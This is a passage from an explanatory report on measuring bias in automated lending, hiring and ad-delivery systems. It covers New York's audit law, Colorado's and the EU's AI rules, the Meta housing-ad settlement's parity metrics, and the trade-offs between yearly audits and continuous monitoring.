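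| Meta settlement, 2022 to 2026 | Meta, checked by an outside reviewer | Who sees housing ads, by sex and estimated race | Every four months | Numerical targets | Court action if problems persist |

### Hiring tools in New York and the four-fifths rule

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most often selected group, which extends the demographic parity ratio to several groups. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of its selection rate. The employer then publishes a summary.

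New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although a rejected applicant could use the figure in a discrimination case. Skipping the audit risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines also call for larger employers to check for adverse impact at least once a year. An employer with a ratio below 80% can still argue that its selection method is job-related and necessary.

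Federal support for the rule has weakened. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate impact, which is harm to a group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind parts of the guidelines. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue.

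### Colorado drops its impact assessment

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to complete an impact assessment when they deployed a high-risk system, once a year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, according to Liu. The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the June 30 start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

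The replacement covers lending as well as jobs, housing and insurance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which start on January 1, 2027:

- The company must tell people when they are dealing with an automated system that materially influences such decisions.
- After an unfavourable decision, it has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language.
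- The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.
- The company must keep records that show its compliance for at least three years.

The attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation before taking action. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act from taking effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

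If the lender in the running example operated in Colorado and wasn't exempt from the act, it would have to give an explanation to each of the roughly 350 applicants it refuses every day, but it wouldn't have to count how many of them belonged to group B. An applicant who asks for a review might get a wrong decision reversed, but no single applicant can see that a group's approval rate has fallen from 30% to 20%.

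### Monitoring duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act classes most credit scoring and hiring systems as high-risk. Article 72 requires the developer of such a system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or, as Liu points out, what should trigger a review. A system needs a new conformity assessment, the check it must pass before sale, only if someone substantially modifies it.

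The company that uses the system must also monitor it and must generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months, a minimum too short for comparing one summer with the next.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

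A developer that wants to compare ethnic groups also needs permission to use data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive. The AI Act as passed in 2024 allows this for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These rules suit a one-off correction better than continuous monitoring, which needs group data for as long as the system runs. The 2024 Act gave this permission only to developers, but the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal extended it to companies that use AI systems, so a lender that bought its model should check the amended text.

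Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes moderation decisions public. It created the database that Baumeister and colleagues used in their Google Play test. Instagram alone adds about 5.5 million records a day. Anyone can monitor the database, but it contains no personal data about users, so outsiders can compare decisions across languages but not across ethnic groups.

### How Meta had to measure its housing ads

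The most detailed example of repeated parity measurement comes from a settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta. In June 2022, the department sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's system for choosing who sees an ad discriminated in housing. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System that would bring the demographic makeup of an ad's audience closer to that of the people who could have seen it.

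The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the comparison. The eligible audience consists of users who match the advertiser's targeting choices and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Each user counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time, so the reference is itself a 30-day sliding window. The actual audience consists of those who saw the housing ad. Meta calculates two figures:

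- Variance = half the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between the group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions
- Coverage = share of ads with a variance at or below a limit

An impression is one display of an ad. If men make up 60% of the eligible audience but receive 68% of the impressions, the variance for sex is (8 + 8)/2 = 8%, which is within a 10% limit but over a 5% one.

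The coverage targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed fixed. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer, gives these figures for ads with at least 300 impressions:

| Group and variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
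| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse had already verified compliance for the last four months of 2023, when the final targets first applied.

Some ads would exceed the limits even if delivery were neutral. If the audience is half women and impressions are independent, chance alone would push the variance for sex above 5% in about one in 12 ads with 300 impressions each, and about one in 600 ads with 1,000 impressions each. Chance also produces more variance across four racial groups than across two sexes, which may be one reason the targets for race were lower.

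Coverage also ignores the direction of a disparity. If Black users' share of impressions on every housing ad were four percentage points below their share of the eligible audience, and the other groups made up the difference, coverage at the 5% limit would still be 100%. A signed average across ads would reveal this pattern.

### Estimated race and missing users

Meta took users' sex from their profiles and estimated their race with BISG, using the 50% cut-off mentioned earlier. It then added random noise to the group totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse received only totals for each ad, so it tested Meta's method on an artificial dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads. The two firms' counts for each racial group differed by at most about 0.02%. This agreement confirms that Meta carried out BISG as described, but not that BISG assigned real users to the right groups.

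The choice of cut-off had a modest effect. When Guidehouse used 60% on the artificial data, coverage for race among ads with at least 300 impressions fell by 1.9 points at the 5% variance limit and rose by 1.9 points at the 10% limit. Both changes were smaller than the margins by which Meta had beaten its targets.

Some impressions weren't counted because Meta didn't know the user's sex or location, or because an area or an audience was too small for an estimate. For 1.67% of ads, the number of impressions counted by sex differed from the number counted by race by more than 20%. Guidehouse reran the calculation, counting ads affected by missing users or undersized samples as failures. Coverage for race at the 10% limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. Any operator with incomplete group data could run the same worst-case check.

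### What the targets left out

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* criticises the settlement for counting impressions instead of people, so showing an ad ten times to 50 women counts the same as showing it once to 500. The terms also allow Meta to even out the audience by showing the ad to fewer people overall. In the paper's experiments with real ads, the system reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached.

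The reports were also slow. The period that began on May 1, 2024 ended on August 31, Meta reported on September 30, and Guidehouse published its findings on October 30. A fault on the first day would have taken six months to appear in a public report, and a brief fault might never have appeared. If coverage for race at the 10% limit had halved for one week, with ads spread evenly over the four months, the overall figure would have dropped from 83.8% to about 81.4%, which would still have met the target.

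There was no automatic penalty for missing a target. Meta would have had to explain the cause and propose a remedy. After two misses in a row, either side could have started a dispute procedure that could end in court.

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the agreement has not required Meta to report its results or pay for a reviewer since then. The system may well continue, because Meta had already voluntarily applied it to job and credit ads. A month before the deadline, *Into the Unknown* (2026) described it as operating on all three kinds of ad. Meta also faces a private lawsuit over the delivery of education ads. A court in Washington, D.C. has refused to dismiss that case, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*.

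Other settlements require less. Liu notes that the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed in 2024 to have an outside party validate any new score before use. This validation happens before release, so it does not monitor the score in use.

### A yearly audit is a one-year window

Suppose an auditor calculates the lender's approval rates once a year from all of that year's decisions. With 182,500 decisions, 18,250 of them about group B, the 95% margin for the parity gap is only 0.007. But like any long window, it dilutes recent changes. If group B's approval rate falls from 30% to 20% some time before the audit, the auditor will see these figures:

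| Days between the fall and the audit | Gap over the year | Ratio over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.91 |
| 219 | 0.060 | 0.80 |
| 365 | 0.100 | 0.67 |

The true ratio is 0.67 from the first day, but the yearly ratio doesn't drop below 0.8 until the lower approval rate has lasted more than seven months. If the rate falls 219 days before an audit, the lender just passes. By the next audit, a year later, the lower rate will have lasted 584 days and group B will have received about 2,900 fewer loans. The moving average described earlier would detect the same change in about six days, after group B had missed roughly 30 loans.

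Opposite changes within the year can also cancel out, as they can in a 30-day window.

Much of this problem comes from the yearly average and the 0.8 limit, not from the yearly schedule. In the first row of the table, the gap is already slightly larger than its margin of error, so an auditor who tested for any difference would have a fair chance of finding it. The auditor could also calculate a gap for each month from the same data. With a Bonferroni correction for the twelve tests, a monthly gap above about 0.036 would count as significant. The lender would then learn of the fall at the next audit, if it had lasted a few weeks.

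### Why fixed audits are still useful

A year of data can reveal a lasting gap of 0.01 that a 30-day window, with its margin of 0.024, would usually miss. It also averages out seasonal variation. Because the date is fixed in advance, an ordinary pointwise test is enough, and at the 5% level it produces a false finding only about once in 20 years.

Fixed audits are also easier to compare. New York's auditors all calculate the same ratio, whereas two lenders running their own monitors might choose different windows, limits and definitions of the gap. Meta's four-monthly figures were comparable over time because the agreement fixed the formula and the targets.

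Continuous monitoring is harder to keep independent. A lender that runs its own monitor also sets the threshold and decides which alarms to look into. The Meta agreement excluded any reviewer who had already worked on the matter for either side, and required candidates to disclose other work for either side in the past five years. The reviewer, Guidehouse, was still not fully independent, because Meta proposed it and paid its fees.

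Outside checks also cost money and expose sensitive data, so a small employer might manage one a year but not one every week. Once the lender has the data, it can run its own monitor every day at little extra cost.

Liu uses the Cook County assessments to argue that audits should happen when the market changes instead of on a fixed schedule. Neither Colorado's abandoned 90-day rule nor the EU's rule on modified systems does this. When the large employer closed and group B's incomes fell, the lender's model stayed the same, so neither rule would have required a new assessment. A regulator could keep the yearly audit and require an extra one when a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor would have to track each group separately, because the closure barely changed applicants' incomes overall.
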